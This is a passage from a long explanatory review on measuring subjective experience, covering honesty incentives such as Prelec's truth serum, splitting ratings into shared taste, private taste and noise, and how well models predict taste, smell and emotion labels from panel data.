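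The results for the truth serum look better. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, 24 of which were made up. Without special incentives, people claimed to recognize 20% of the made-up items, and when paid 10 cents for each item they said they recognized, they claimed 42%. A third group learned that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would earn $25. They claimed 14%, and the figure was the same when they also got the 10 cents. In another experiment, the rate of false claims was 21% with the truth serum and 52% among people who had signed an oath to tell the truth.

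But these participants had been told that honesty pays. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that it would work just as well if nobody calculated a score. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues separated the effect of such claims from the effect of scoring in large online experiments where people reported their own coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for certain results. Lehmann reports that telling them an algorithm could detect truthfulness reduced the exaggeration, and that showing them their scores added little. The best evidence for the scoring itself is a small experiment by Weaver and Prelec, in which 27 people saw their payments without any explanation and made false claims less often as the survey went on.

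None of this involved sensations. The closest study in Lehmann's review is by Baillon and colleagues (2022), who asked people about their own health and well-being. People paid according to the truth serum gave the same answers as people paid a flat fee. Everyone may already have been honest, or the incentive may have had no effect, and without made-up items there is no way to tell which. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms yet, mainly because people don't understand them.

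### Recent uses in AI

Developers of AI systems have nevertheless begun to use them. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked online workers how to measure fairness in algorithms. It scored answers to the most subjective multiple-choice question with a simplified truth serum and paid the top 10% of scorers a $5 "honesty bonus". The method doesn't apply to questions that required a number, so the bonus for those went to the most detailed and persuasive explanations.

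In two papers from 2026, the answers come from language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* calculates Prelec's score over groups of 64 responses and uses it to train a model not to flatter users. These methods may improve answers to factual questions, where a common truth links the models' answers, but private tastes have no such common truth.

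### Repeated items and hidden duplicates

A much simpler check is to serve the same soup twice under different code numbers, or to repeat a comparison with the order reversed. The repeats must be hidden, since a taster who notices them can copy the earlier answer.

Suppose the company repeats eight comparisons and keeps only tasters who repeat their original choice in at least seven. Someone who answers at random has a 3.5% chance of passing. But a careful taster who finds the soups hard to tell apart, and repeats a choice 85% of the time, has only a 66% chance. Requiring six matches raises the careful taster's chance to 89%, but lets through 14% of people who answer at random. The company should therefore repeat pairs that differ clearly, and allow enough time between them for the first soup's taste to fade.

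Reversing the order also exposes people who always choose the first sample. But duplicates can't detect a consistent strategy. Someone who rates every soup 3 out of 5 passes, as does someone who always guesses the majority's answer or always exaggerates in the same direction.

The company can catch some of these people with a sensory version of the made-up names, such as plain water among the bitter solutions or a vibration that never starts. But a wrong answer may still be honest. More than half of Weaver and Prelec's truth-serum group claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it resembles "interjection". Similarly, water may really taste bitter to a taster who has just eaten chicory.

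## Separating shared taste, private taste and noise

Repeated items help identify careless tasters. They also help show how much of the disagreement between Ana and Ben comes from lasting differences in taste and how much is noise, which would appear even between Ana's own answers to the same item. The food company needs to know this because a recipe that suits the average taste will suit everyone if tasters disagree only because of noise, but may suit hardly any of them if their tastes differ.

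### Five parts of a rating

Suppose many people rate how much they like many soups, from 0 to 100. Statisticians divide each rating into five parts:

y = μ + a_x + b_i + c_ix + e

The grand mean μ is the average of all ratings. The item effect a_x is how far soup x's average lies above or below μ, and it represents shared taste. The rater effect b_i is how far person i's average lies above or below μ. The interaction c_ix is person i's lasting preference for or against soup x, beyond what μ, a_x and b_i predict, and it represents private taste. The error e is whatever changes when the same person rates the same soup again.

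Suppose the grand mean is 50, people like the chicory soup 10 points more than the average soup, and Ana's ratings run 5 points below other people's. Her predicted rating is 55, but she gives the soup 35. The missing 20 points could be private taste or error, and one rating isn't enough to tell which. If she tastes the soup again a week later and gives it 39, her average is 37. A simple estimate is that private taste lowered both ratings by 18 points, while error lowered the first by 2 and raised the second by 2.

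A model given only the recipe can learn μ and a_x. If it is also given the taster's identity, it can learn b_i and c_ix. No model can learn the error e, so e limits how accurately anyone can predict a single rating.

The labels "shared taste" and "private taste" are slightly inaccurate, because these terms also reflect how people use the rating scale. Ana's 5 points may mean that she enjoys soup less than others do, or only that she avoids high numbers. If Ben ranks the soups exactly as the group does but spreads his ratings twice as widely, a soup that the group puts 10 points above its average will be 20 points above his, and the extra 10 points will count as private taste. Benjamin and colleagues found that a person's spread is very stable, so repeating the ratings doesn't solve this problem. Dividing each person's ratings by their own spread does solve it, but it also hides any real difference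 in how strongly people feel.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Noise can be large even among experts. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analyzed four years of a contest in which 65 to 70 expert judges a year, in panels of four, tasted flights of 30 wines. Each flight included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.

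Private taste can't explain these differences, because a judge who loves oaky wine should overrate all three glasses. The differences must come from things like the previous wine, tiredness or chance, which are part of the error in the five-part formula.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The usual analysis assumes the error is the same size for every item, so a company that relied on it would probably overestimate the noise in ratings of its worst soups and underestimate it for its best ones, the ones it most needs to tell apart.

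The error is easier to understand if we treat each answer as one of several the person might have given. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* treats a rating as a random draw from a distribution and aims to measure how wide that distribution is.

### Faces and abstract paintings

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used repeated ratings to ask whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. His "beholder index" gives the private share of stable taste. It has two versions because of the doubt about the rater effect. If V stands for the variance of each part, meaning its average squared size, then

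bi₁ = V_interaction / (V_interaction + V_item)

bi₂ = (V_interaction + V_rater) / (V_interaction + V_item + V_rater)

The first version treats differences between people's average ratings as differences in how they use the rating scale, while the second counts them as private taste. Both leave out error. An index above 0.5 means private taste outweighs shared taste.

Hönekopp concluded that shared and private taste contribute about equally to judgments of faces. For women judging men, the two versions of his index put private taste's share at 0.37 and 0.53, so which kind of taste contributed more depended on the version used.

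Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to art. They had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 male faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for liking, on a 7-point scale, and do it all again a week later. Half of the women gave their own opinion, and the variation in their ratings divided up as follows:

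| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Rater-by-item interaction (private taste) | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Rater | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Error | 18.2% | 22.6% |

The first beholder index is 0.36 for faces, almost the same as Hönekopp's figure, and 0.74 for paintings. The second is 0.44 for faces and 0.79 for paintings. The difference between faces and paintings is large on both versions, but Leder and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant because they knew of no adequate method.

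Without the second session, the researchers could not have separated the interaction from the error. Counting the error as part of the interaction would have raised the first index for faces from 0.36 to about 0.50, making taste in faces look evenly split between shared and private. Two sessions are the minimum, and estimates based on only two can still change considerably when researchers add more.

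The split also depends on which items people rate. Hönekopp warned that a set of similar items exaggerates private taste, since there is little for people to agree about. If the paintings had differed twice as much in average appeal, with private preferences just as strong, the item variance would have been four times as large and the index would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.42. The estimate that taste in abstract art is 74% private therefore applies to these paintings and these raters. Leder and colleagues had used earlier ratings to choose a varied set, which makes the high figure more convincing.

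### Agreement between raters and stability of the mean

Few datasets contain repeated ratings, so developers usually report a statistic that needs only one rating per person and item. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected if ratings were dealt out to items at random:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference between two ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Thomas and colleagues report an alpha of 0.077 for their food tasters, which means that disagreement about a product was 92.3% of what chance would produce. Researchers who sort texts into categories often want an alpha of at least 0.8, which is reasonable when raters apply the same rules. For liking, a low alpha may simply mean that people like different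 things.

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items. One version includes rater variance in the total, so a rater who always answers 10 points higher than the others counts as disagreeing. Among the women in Leder and colleagues' study, this version gives about 0.45 for faces and 0.16 for paintings, while a version that leaves out rater variance gives about 0.50 and 0.19. In all these statistics, private taste and error both count as disagreement.

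Averaging changes the picture. Let r be the share of variation in single ratings that comes from the items, which leaves 1 − r for everything else. An average over k raters keeps the item effects in full. If the raters answer independently, it also divides the variance of everything else by k. The items' share of the variation in the averages is therefore

r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

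This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The result is the reliability of the mean. The foods in Thomas and colleagues' dataset have at least 100 ratings each, so taking their alpha as r gives

100 × 0.077 / (1 + 99 × 0.077) = 7.7 / 8.623 ≈ 0.89

If another 100 people from the same population rated the same foods, their averages should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.89. A panel's average can therefore be very stable even when its members barely agree. With two panels of 10 the correlation would be only 0.45, and with two panels of 1,000 it would be 0.99.

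The calculation doesn't show why the members barely agree. A panel of people who share exactly the same taste but answer carelessly could have an r of 0.077, and so could a panel of careful people with strong private tastes. Either panel's average would then have a reliability of 0.89. The careless panel's average is a better guide to each member's taste than that person's own rating, but the careful panel's average is a poor guide to almost everyone's. To find out which panel it has, the company needs members to rate the same items more than once.

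A stable average does not predict single ratings well. With an r of 0.077, the average of 100 people accounts for only about 7% of the variation in one taster's ratings. The formula also doesn't show whether a stable average measures anything real, since a bias that everyone shares makes an average more stable too.

Researchers have nevertheless often taken a stable average as proof of agreement. They report Cronbach's alpha, which uses a single set of ratings to estimate the reliability of their mean, and so rises with the number of raters. Hönekopp objected that even modest agreement can therefore produce a high alpha. For the paintings, for example, any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2, but alpha was 0.92, which is what the Spearman–Brown formula gives for 47 raters. With 200 raters, a correlation of 0.05 between raters would give an alpha of 0.91.

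Stable averages carry over to new raters, as the formula predicts. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people rated pop singing. Individual raters agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16), but the average ratings from a German group and an American group were highly correlated.

The reliability of the mean also helps interpret people's guesses about each other's taste. Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and guess how much people in general would like each picture. For faces, the average guesses correlated at 0.98 with the first half's average opinions. Cronbach's alpha for faces was also about 0.98, so a second group giving its own opinions would have done equally well, and the guessers may just have reported what they liked. For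 paintings, the correlation was 0.64, well below the 0.92 expected from a second group's own opinions. Here the women seem to have tried to guess other people's taste, and they were partly wrong. Such errors could affect any payment scheme that relies on raters' predictions about each other.

### Landscapes, buildings and voices

Private taste matters more for some things than for others. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, had separate groups rate pictures of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. Bruder and colleagues later used the published data to calculate how well one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks.

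Those differences could have come from noise if people had rated buildings less consistently than landscapes. To check, Vessel and colleagues had the same people rate both in a second experiment. People agreed with each other more about landscapes, but their ratings were equally consistent for both, so the difference must lie in their tastes. The paper's explanation is that natural things matter to everyone in similar ways, whereas people's responses to buildings and art depend on their own experiences.

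Bruder and colleagues tested that idea on voices. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and speaking the words as if to an adult or to a baby. In two sessions, 62 listeners rated all 330 recordings from 1 to 9. If natural things produce more agreement, listeners should agree most about lullabies, which exist across cultures, and least about opera. But the correlation between a listener's ratings and everyone else's average was 0.51 for lullabies, 0.49 for opera and 0.40 for pop. Half the listeners liked opera, and shared expertise may have made their ratings more similar, but the comparison between opera fans and other listeners was inconclusive. Listeners agreed most about baby talk (0.54), apparently because so many disliked it.

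Private taste outweighed shared taste for all five kinds of voice, with a first beholder index between 0.59 and 0.75. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95, which on its own could easily suggest the opposite. The second index was much higher than the first, at 0.80 to 0.90. For lullabies, it implies that differences between listeners' average ratings were about twice as large as shared and private taste combined, so the estimate of private taste depends heavily on whether those differences only reflect how listeners used the rating scale.

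These results fit the wider literature. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that studies commonly attribute at least half of the variation in aesthetic judgments to individual differences. The faces in the Vienna study are something of an exception.

### People with unusual taste

Average ratings also fit some people better than others. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, asked whether people whose taste in images differs from the average also differ from it in their taste in sounds. They had 100 people rate 88 images, such as a brick wall and an office, and 88 sounds, such as typing and thunder, online, then repeated the experiment with another 100 people. They measured each person's taste typicality as the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone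 else's. Typicality averaged about 0.66 for images and 0.56 for sounds, and nobody had a negative score.

People with unusual taste in images also tended to have unusual taste in sounds, with a correlation of 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second. Careless answers could produce such a link, since someone who clicks at random looks unusual in everything. But when Chen and colleagues allowed for how consistently people answered repeated items, the correlations fell only to 0.21 and 0.30. If this extends to other senses, a company that designs all its products for the average taste will tend to disappoint the same customers.

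Chen and colleagues also conclude that people's tastes differ mainly in typicality. They used principal component analysis to search for a few patterns that together reproduce most of the ratings. In the first experiment, one pattern accounted for 46% of the variation for images and 35% for sounds. The next pattern accounted for no more than 7.5% in either experiment. People's typicality correlated almost perfectly with how strongly they followed the main pattern.

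However, the main pattern looks very much like the average taste itself. If a person's ratings correlate at 0.66 with the average, the average accounts for 0.66², or about 44%, of the variation in them. The same calculation for sounds gives 32%. These results are so close to the reported 46% and 35% that the reported figures probably measure how much taste people share rather than how they differ. The absence of a second large pattern suggests that these raters, unlike the people who tasted sugar water, did not fall into a few clear types, so sorting them into groups would have captured little of their private taste.

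### Two answers from the same ratings

Even with repeated ratings, researchers can disagree about how much taste is shared because they calculate it differently. For example, given the variances that Leder and colleagues report for the faces in the Vienna study, two women's ratings should correlate at about 0.505, and one woman's ratings from the two sessions at about 0.795. Dividing the first correlation by the second removes the effect of noise and gives 0.64, which equals 1 − bi₁. By this measure, taste in faces is 64% shared.

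In 2015, Germine and colleagues introduced another index, which squares the correlations before dividing. For the same two numbers, it gives about 0.40, so the change of formula alone puts the private share of taste in faces at 60%.

Without any noise, the average of a very large panel would account for 64% of the variation in Ana's taste in faces, while Ben's ratings alone would account for 40%. A company that plans to use a panel's average should look at the 64%. The squared version also counts opposite tastes as agreement, because squaring makes a negative correlation positive.

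The choice of formula affects comparisons between kinds of items less than it affects the overall level of agreement. Bruder and colleagues calculated several measures of agreement about the voices they studied. The levels differed greatly, but the kinds of voice came out in roughly the same order, with the most agreement about baby talk and the least about ordinary speech. A claim that people agree more about one kind of thing than another is therefore safer than a claim that taste is mostly shared or mostly private.

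## Taste and smell: predicting the average of a panel

The food company could give its soups to a trained panel or a consumer panel. A trained panel is a small group who learn a common vocabulary from reference samples and use it to describe products. A consumer panel is a larger, untrained group whose members mostly rate how much they like the products. Developers fit models to averages from both kinds of panel.

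For *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (2022), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues taught people 55 odor words by pairing each word with a picture and something to sniff, then tested them on 20 common odors. People joined the smell panel only if they chose reasonable words and gave similar answers when they smelled the same odors again (a correlation above 0.35).

Training of this kind mostly changes how people report. Suppose the company gives Ana and Ben a quinine solution and tells them both to call its bitterness 50. If the solution produces a sensation of 60 in Ana and 40 in Ben, they now use the same number for different experiences. A soup that is half as bitter as the quinine to each of them gets a 25 from both. Calibration therefore removes differences in how they use the scale, but also any overall difference in how strongly they taste bitterness.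 This helps the company describe its soups but makes it harder to learn how strongly Ana reacts.

Disagreement about particular compounds remains. If chicory tastes more bitter than the quinine to Ana and less bitter to Ben, she will rate it above 50 and he will rate it below 50, however much they practice.

Screening also reduces disagreement by excluding people. Someone who honestly reports that a common odor smells different to them than to most people may fail the entry test, along with people who answer carelessly. The average of those who pass is more stable, but it represents a narrower range of perception.

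Lee and colleagues found that even after training and screening, panelists agreed poorly about "musk" and "hay", though they agreed well about familiar food smells such as "nutty" and "garlic". The researchers attribute the difference to how well people know the words, and add that genes may also play a part for musk.

### Tasters with different receptors

*Machine Learning for Scent Prediction* (2022), a blog post by a member of the team that built the odor map, compares smell with color vision. People have three types of color receptor but hundreds of types of odor receptor, so two people's sense of smell can differ in many more ways than their color vision.

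For taste, the clearest case is a bitter receptor gene that accounts for 50 to 80% of the variation in people's thresholds for two laboratory compounds. This is a large effect for one gene, equivalent to a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between a person's variants and their threshold. The gene should have a smaller effect on how food tastes, because foods contain many bitter compounds, which act on several receptors.

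A gene like this can distort the average of a small panel. Suppose a third of people can't taste the main bitter compound in a soup and rate its bitterness at 0, while everyone else rates it at 60. The population average is 40. A panel of 15 would include five nontasters on average, but about one panel in six would have at most two or at least eight. The soup would average 52 with two nontasters and 28 with eight.

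Testing the same panel again would not reveal the problem, because the panelists would still have the same genes. When Lee and colleagues had their panel rate odors twice, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.80. This is better than earlier researchers got from untrained people, but it shows only that these panelists were consistent. Another 15 people might have been just as consistent but produced somewhat different averages.

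### A model as good as the median panelist

Lee and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict how a molecule smells from its structure alone. The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and learns which arrangements go with which smells. They trained it on about 5,000 molecules that two fragrance and flavor databases describe with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network places each molecule in a space where molecules that smell alike lie close together, even if their structures look quite different. They call this space the principal odor map.

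The panel then smelled 400 molecules that the model had never seen, of which 320 remained after the researchers removed samples that were too weak or contaminated. The model came closer to the panel's average description than the median panelist did for 53% of these molecules. An older kind of model trained on the same data did so for 41%. A score of 53% is close to a tie, even though the panelists could smell the samples and the model had only a structural formula.

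The study also found a problem with the stimulus, which is supposed to be easy to check. The researchers analyzed 50 of their samples and found that the intended molecule alone caused the smell in only 12. In 18, impurities caused all of it. One sample that the panel described as buttery contained traces of diacetyl, a compound known for its buttery smell. A model that learns to connect "buttery" with the intended molecule would learn a mistake that every panelist shares.

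Researchers have since moved on to mixtures, which make up most real smells. *olBlend* (2026) reviews evidence that the components of a mixture can suppress each other, and several recent models try to learn such interactions. These interactions may matter less than researchers expected. *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure* (Mainland, 2026) reports that a trained panel rated 432 mixtures of 144 odorants, and that a simple average of the components' qualities explained nearly all of the mixtures.

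*A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (2026) came out of an open competition to predict how different two mixtures smell. The best models relied heavily on a small set of features related to the words people use to describe the smell of single molecules. DREAM Challenges, which ran the competition, then held another on more than 650 mixtures. Entrants had to predict how a panel of at least 15 trained people would describe each mixture using a set of 51 words.

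*Grounding olfactory perception in language* found that odor spaces built by different methods resemble each other closely. One model's internal features could predict positions in the principal odor map with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the maps capture something real about how people in general describe smells, though models with similar training data could also share the same errors. Because human ratings of complex mixtures are scarce, *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) takes its training labels from language models and uses human descriptions as a separate check.

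### TasteBench

Thomas and colleagues applied the comparison with the median panelist to food. Their benchmark uses tastings run by NECTAR, a nonprofit that recruits untrained consumers. 2,684 omnivores tasted 121 plant-based meats, and 2,183 omnivores and vegetarians tasted 94 dairy-free products. Each person rated only some of the products in a category, over two sessions on separate days. These ratings determine the correct order of the products in each of the benchmark's 935 pairs.

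The best model combines a Bradley–Terry model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model released in February 2026. The Bradley–Terry part learns from ingredients, nutrition facts, photos and an estimate of each food's chemical composition, while Gemini sees only the ingredients and photos. Thomas and colleagues report how often different judges put a pair in the same order:

| Who is compared | Pairs in the same order |
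|---|---|
| One taster and another taster | 54.7% |
| The median taster and the average of the others | 65.0% |
| The best model and the panel average, on pairs the same tasters rated | 66.1% |
| The best model and the panel average, on all 935 pairs | 68.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The fair comparison is between 65.0% and 66.1%, because those figures cover the same pairs. The model's margin of error runs from about 60% to 72%, so the result is a tie. Individual tasters varied a lot, and the middle half scored between 50% and 75%.

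The paper sets the ceiling for any model at 0.825, which is the split-half reliability, a measure of how well the averages of two halves of the panel match. This is probably too low. Both halves contain noise, whereas a perfect model of the population's average would contain none, so only the panel's noise would count against it. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and correlate at ρ, they put a pair in the same order with probability

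1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The Spearman–Brown formula gave a reliability of about 0.89 for averages over 100 of these tasters. A perfect model would correlate with the panel's averages at √0.89, or 0.94, and would order about 89% of pairs correctly, well above 68%.

### Why a model doesn't need to taste

A model with no tongue can predict a panel's average rating as well as a person who has just eaten the food, because private taste and error nearly cancel out in an average over 100 people. When researchers score one taster against that average, they count her private taste as a mistake, just like a careless answer. A model has no private taste, so it can match her by learning only part of what people share, such as finding certain ingredients more convincing than others.

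A model can match a typical taster without learning much about the panel's average. A typical taster's ratings correlate with the average of a very large panel at roughly the square root of alpha (√0.077, or about 0.28), so a model that does equally well accounts for only 7.7% of the variation in the averages. The pairwise results imply that real tasters did somewhat better than this. The best model also did better, with rankings that correlate with the panel's at about 0.42, but most of the variation in the panel's rankings remains unexplained.

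If the median taster and the panel average put 65% of pairs in the same order, then even a model that reproduced the panel's averages exactly would get that taster's order wrong for the other 35%.

The actual model would do worse. Suppose that its errors are unrelated to the ways in which Ana differs from the average, and that she is a median taster. The model orders a pair as Ana does when both agree with the average or both disagree with it:

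0.661 × 0.65 + 0.339 × 0.35 ≈ 0.55

That is about how often two tasters agree. So "as good as a human taster" is an accurate description of the model, but for predicting what Ana would think, it is little better than asking a stranger.

This may be good enough for a company choosing which recipes to send to a panel. Thomas and colleagues put the price of a 20-person university panel at $2,100 and of an outside consumer test at $18,000 to $85,000. They calculate that a company with many burger recipes could raise the average similarity to beef by about 32% by keeping only the 5% with the best predictions. But burgers are one of the model's best categories, with 80% of pairs correct. It got only a third of nugget pairs right, so screening nuggets would have favored the worse products. Each category had only ten products, so luck could explain a good part of that gap.

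### Better chemistry, same ranking

If taste begins with molecules, a model that predicts the taste of molecules more accurately should also rank foods more accurately. Thomas and colleagues tested this with three models that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined, with accuracies ranging from 84% to 90%. They used each model's internal description of the molecules as an input for ranking foods and kept everything else the same.

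More accurate classifiers did not detectably improve the results. With the Bradley–Terry model, the least accurate classifier gave the highest score, 64.0%, against 61.0% and 61.7% for the others, though these differences are within the margin of error. People judging how much a sausage resembles pork also respond to its texture and appearance, which a list of its molecules leaves out. The chemical data were also crude, since the team estimated them from the three main ingredients on the label instead of analyzing the food.

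### Language models as simulated tasters

In the benchmark, Gemini acts as a simulated taster. It reads about two products and predicts which one omnivores would find closer to the animal version in a blind test. An earlier attempt went less well. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 495 pairs of foods that human tasters had clearly told apart on qualities such as saltiness, juiciness or overall satisfaction. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 64% right. A simple rule based on the nutrition label, such as ranking foods by sugar to predict sweetness, got 67%. For overall satisfaction the gap was wider, 64% against 73%.

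In the newer benchmark, Gemini on its own scored 65.4% and the best model trained only on the panel's data scored 61.8%, although the margins of error overlap. The percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the 2025 test left out pairs that the panel could not separate, while Gemini had to order such pairs too. Its result is therefore more impressive than it looks next to o1-preview's.

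One possible explanation is that Gemini recognized the products and remembered their reputations. It identified a specific product in its written reasoning for 12.5% of pairs. To test whether this helped, Thomas and colleagues reran the benchmark and told Gemini to judge only from composition and appearance. Brand mentions fell from 10.8% to 1.7% of pairs, but accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.4%. Gemini was also not significantly more accurate on the pairs where it had identified a product. The control weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Gemini could still have used a product's reputation without mentioning it.

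A simulated taster's answers are noisy too. Gemini changed its answer for about 29% of pairs when the researchers repeated the same question, even with its randomness setting at zero. But this noise doesn't come from differences between people, like the difference between Ana's and Ben's tongues. The question is about omnivores in general, so asking it a hundred times produces a hundred guesses about one average, and the spread of those guesses doesn't measure how much real people differ.

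### Beer, from description to liking

TasteBench's target is similarity to an animal product, which is different from liking. Someone who dislikes the taste of beef may prefer the burger that resembles it least. NECTAR's tasters also rated how much they liked each food, but the benchmark doesn't use those ratings.

Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, had already tried to predict liking itself in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (2024). They measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, had sixteen trained tasters score the beers blind on 50 attributes, and collected 180,000 reviews from the website RateBeer. The tasters and reviewers largely agreed about which beers were bitter, sweet or strong, but their scores for overall appreciation correlated at only 0.29.

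Learning to recognize bitterness doesn't teach anyone how much to enjoy it, so this is roughly what one would expect from training. But the reviewers, unlike the panel, also knew what they were drinking, and their scores correlated more strongly with price (0.49, compared with 0.19 for the panel). Many were enthusiasts who looked down on lager.

The best model accounted for 67% of the variation in the reviewers' appreciation and only 9% in the panel's. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of people. Averaging about 720 reviews per beer removes nearly all the private taste and error, while averaging 16 tasters leaves a lot of both. The reviewers' average may also be easier to predict because it includes their shared prejudices. If enthusiasts mark down every lager, a model can learn to predict those lower scores from the beer's chemistry.

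When the researchers pooled the two sets of scores, the model accounted for only 26% of the variation. The two groups had given different scores to the same beer, so the model had the same problem as the one trained on Ana's and Ben's answers about one soup. Adding the group each score came from as an input raised the figure to 42%, and the group became the model's most important input.

Schreurs and colleagues then tested the model's predictions by changing real beers. They took a blond ale that people didn't much like and raised the compounds that best predicted appreciation to near the top of the range for that style. The trained tasters preferred the altered beer, and a similar mixture without ethanol improved an alcohol-free beer. A preference counted as significant if at least 15 of 20 tasters, or 11 of 13 in the smaller panels, chose the same beer, so up to five tasters out of 20 could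 have preferred the original.

The model would have been unreliable beyond that range. Its predicted appreciation levels off as a compound's concentration rises but never falls, even though ethyl acetate, its most important predictor, smells of nail polish at high concentrations. Commercial brewers rarely sell beer with that fault, so the training data contained no examples of it.

Food Processing's *Making non-alcoholic drinks more realistic using AI* describes a study of alcohol-free drinks that the group published in late 2026. The researchers analyzed 174 beers, 38 of them non-alcoholic, using 224 chemical measurements and 81 sensory scores from tasting panels and online ratings. They used models to look for compounds linked to body and to the impression of alcohol. Glycerol and dextrin were linked to body, while piperine (from black pepper) and nicotinic acid (a form of vitamin B3) gave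 a warming sensation. Small amounts of propanol and butanol supplied a familiar alcoholic smell.

The researchers added mixtures of these compounds to alcohol-free lagers, ales and gin-and-tonics. In blind tests, the altered drinks seemed more alcoholic to tasters, who liked them no less than the unaltered versions. In one gin-and-tonic test, tasters noticed no clear difference in how alcoholic the altered drink and the real one seemed. This is encouraging, although a panel can miss a difference that some drinkers would notice immediately. The researchers had to adjust the mixture for each drink, and it did not fully reproduce the complexity of alcoholic beer.

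## Emotion labels: when observers report someone else's feeling

Members of a taste panel taste the food themselves, but most emotion datasets are labeled by observers who only read a person's text, hear their voice or look at their face. Developers combine several observers' answers, usually by majority vote, and treat the result as the truth when they train and test models.

### Labelling Reddit comments

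*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used dataset in which 82 raters labelled the emotions in 58,009 Reddit comments. The raters could choose one or more of 27 emotions, such as gratitude, annoyance and grief, or mark a comment as neutral. They were told to identify the emotions "expressed by the writer", and to choose neutral if they weren't certain of any. They didn't see who had written a comment or which forum it came from, so they could easily mistake a running joke between regulars for a sincere remark.

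Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. Before training a model, the researchers dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, so two votes were enough to keep a label, even out of five. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three did so for only 31%, so for most comments the label treated as correct had been chosen by only two people.

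The researchers scored their model by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the observers' labels) with recall (the share of the observers' labels that the model finds). The score averaged 0.46 across the emotions. It was 0.86 for gratitude, which people usually express with words like "thanks", and 0 for grief.

Demszky and colleagues also released every rater's individual answers, but many researchers still use only the combined labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, uses 36,308 of the comments, each with a single combined label.

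### Asking the people who had the feelings

The social media posts that Li and colleagues had both authors and observers label allow a direct test of such labels. Of the six observers for each post, three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts as well. The researchers scored each group against the authors' labels:

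| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

The language models had an advantage only in recall. Their labels were correct no more often than those of people similar to the author, but the models applied more labels. This raised their recall because authors often chose several emotions for one post.

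Some of these mismatches are between near-synonyms such as joy and excitement. But when Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, F1 rose only to 0.47 for similar people, 0.45 for different people and 0.54 for the models. Observers did best when a post named the feeling or said "thank you". They did badly on posts like one that only introduced a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Newer models may score higher, but a short post sometimes contains too little information for anyone to identify the feeling.

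Speech gives observers more evidence. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that observers had rated for valence (from negative to positive) and activation (from calm to excited). They then tested the models on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The scores are concordance correlations, which are like ordinary correlations but also fall when predictions are too high, too low or too closely bunched.

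For activation, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, the two models that read transcripts scored about 0.63 against the observers' ratings and about 0.31 against the speakers'. The observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at only about 0.30 for valence and not at all for activation, so better models would not have solved the problem.

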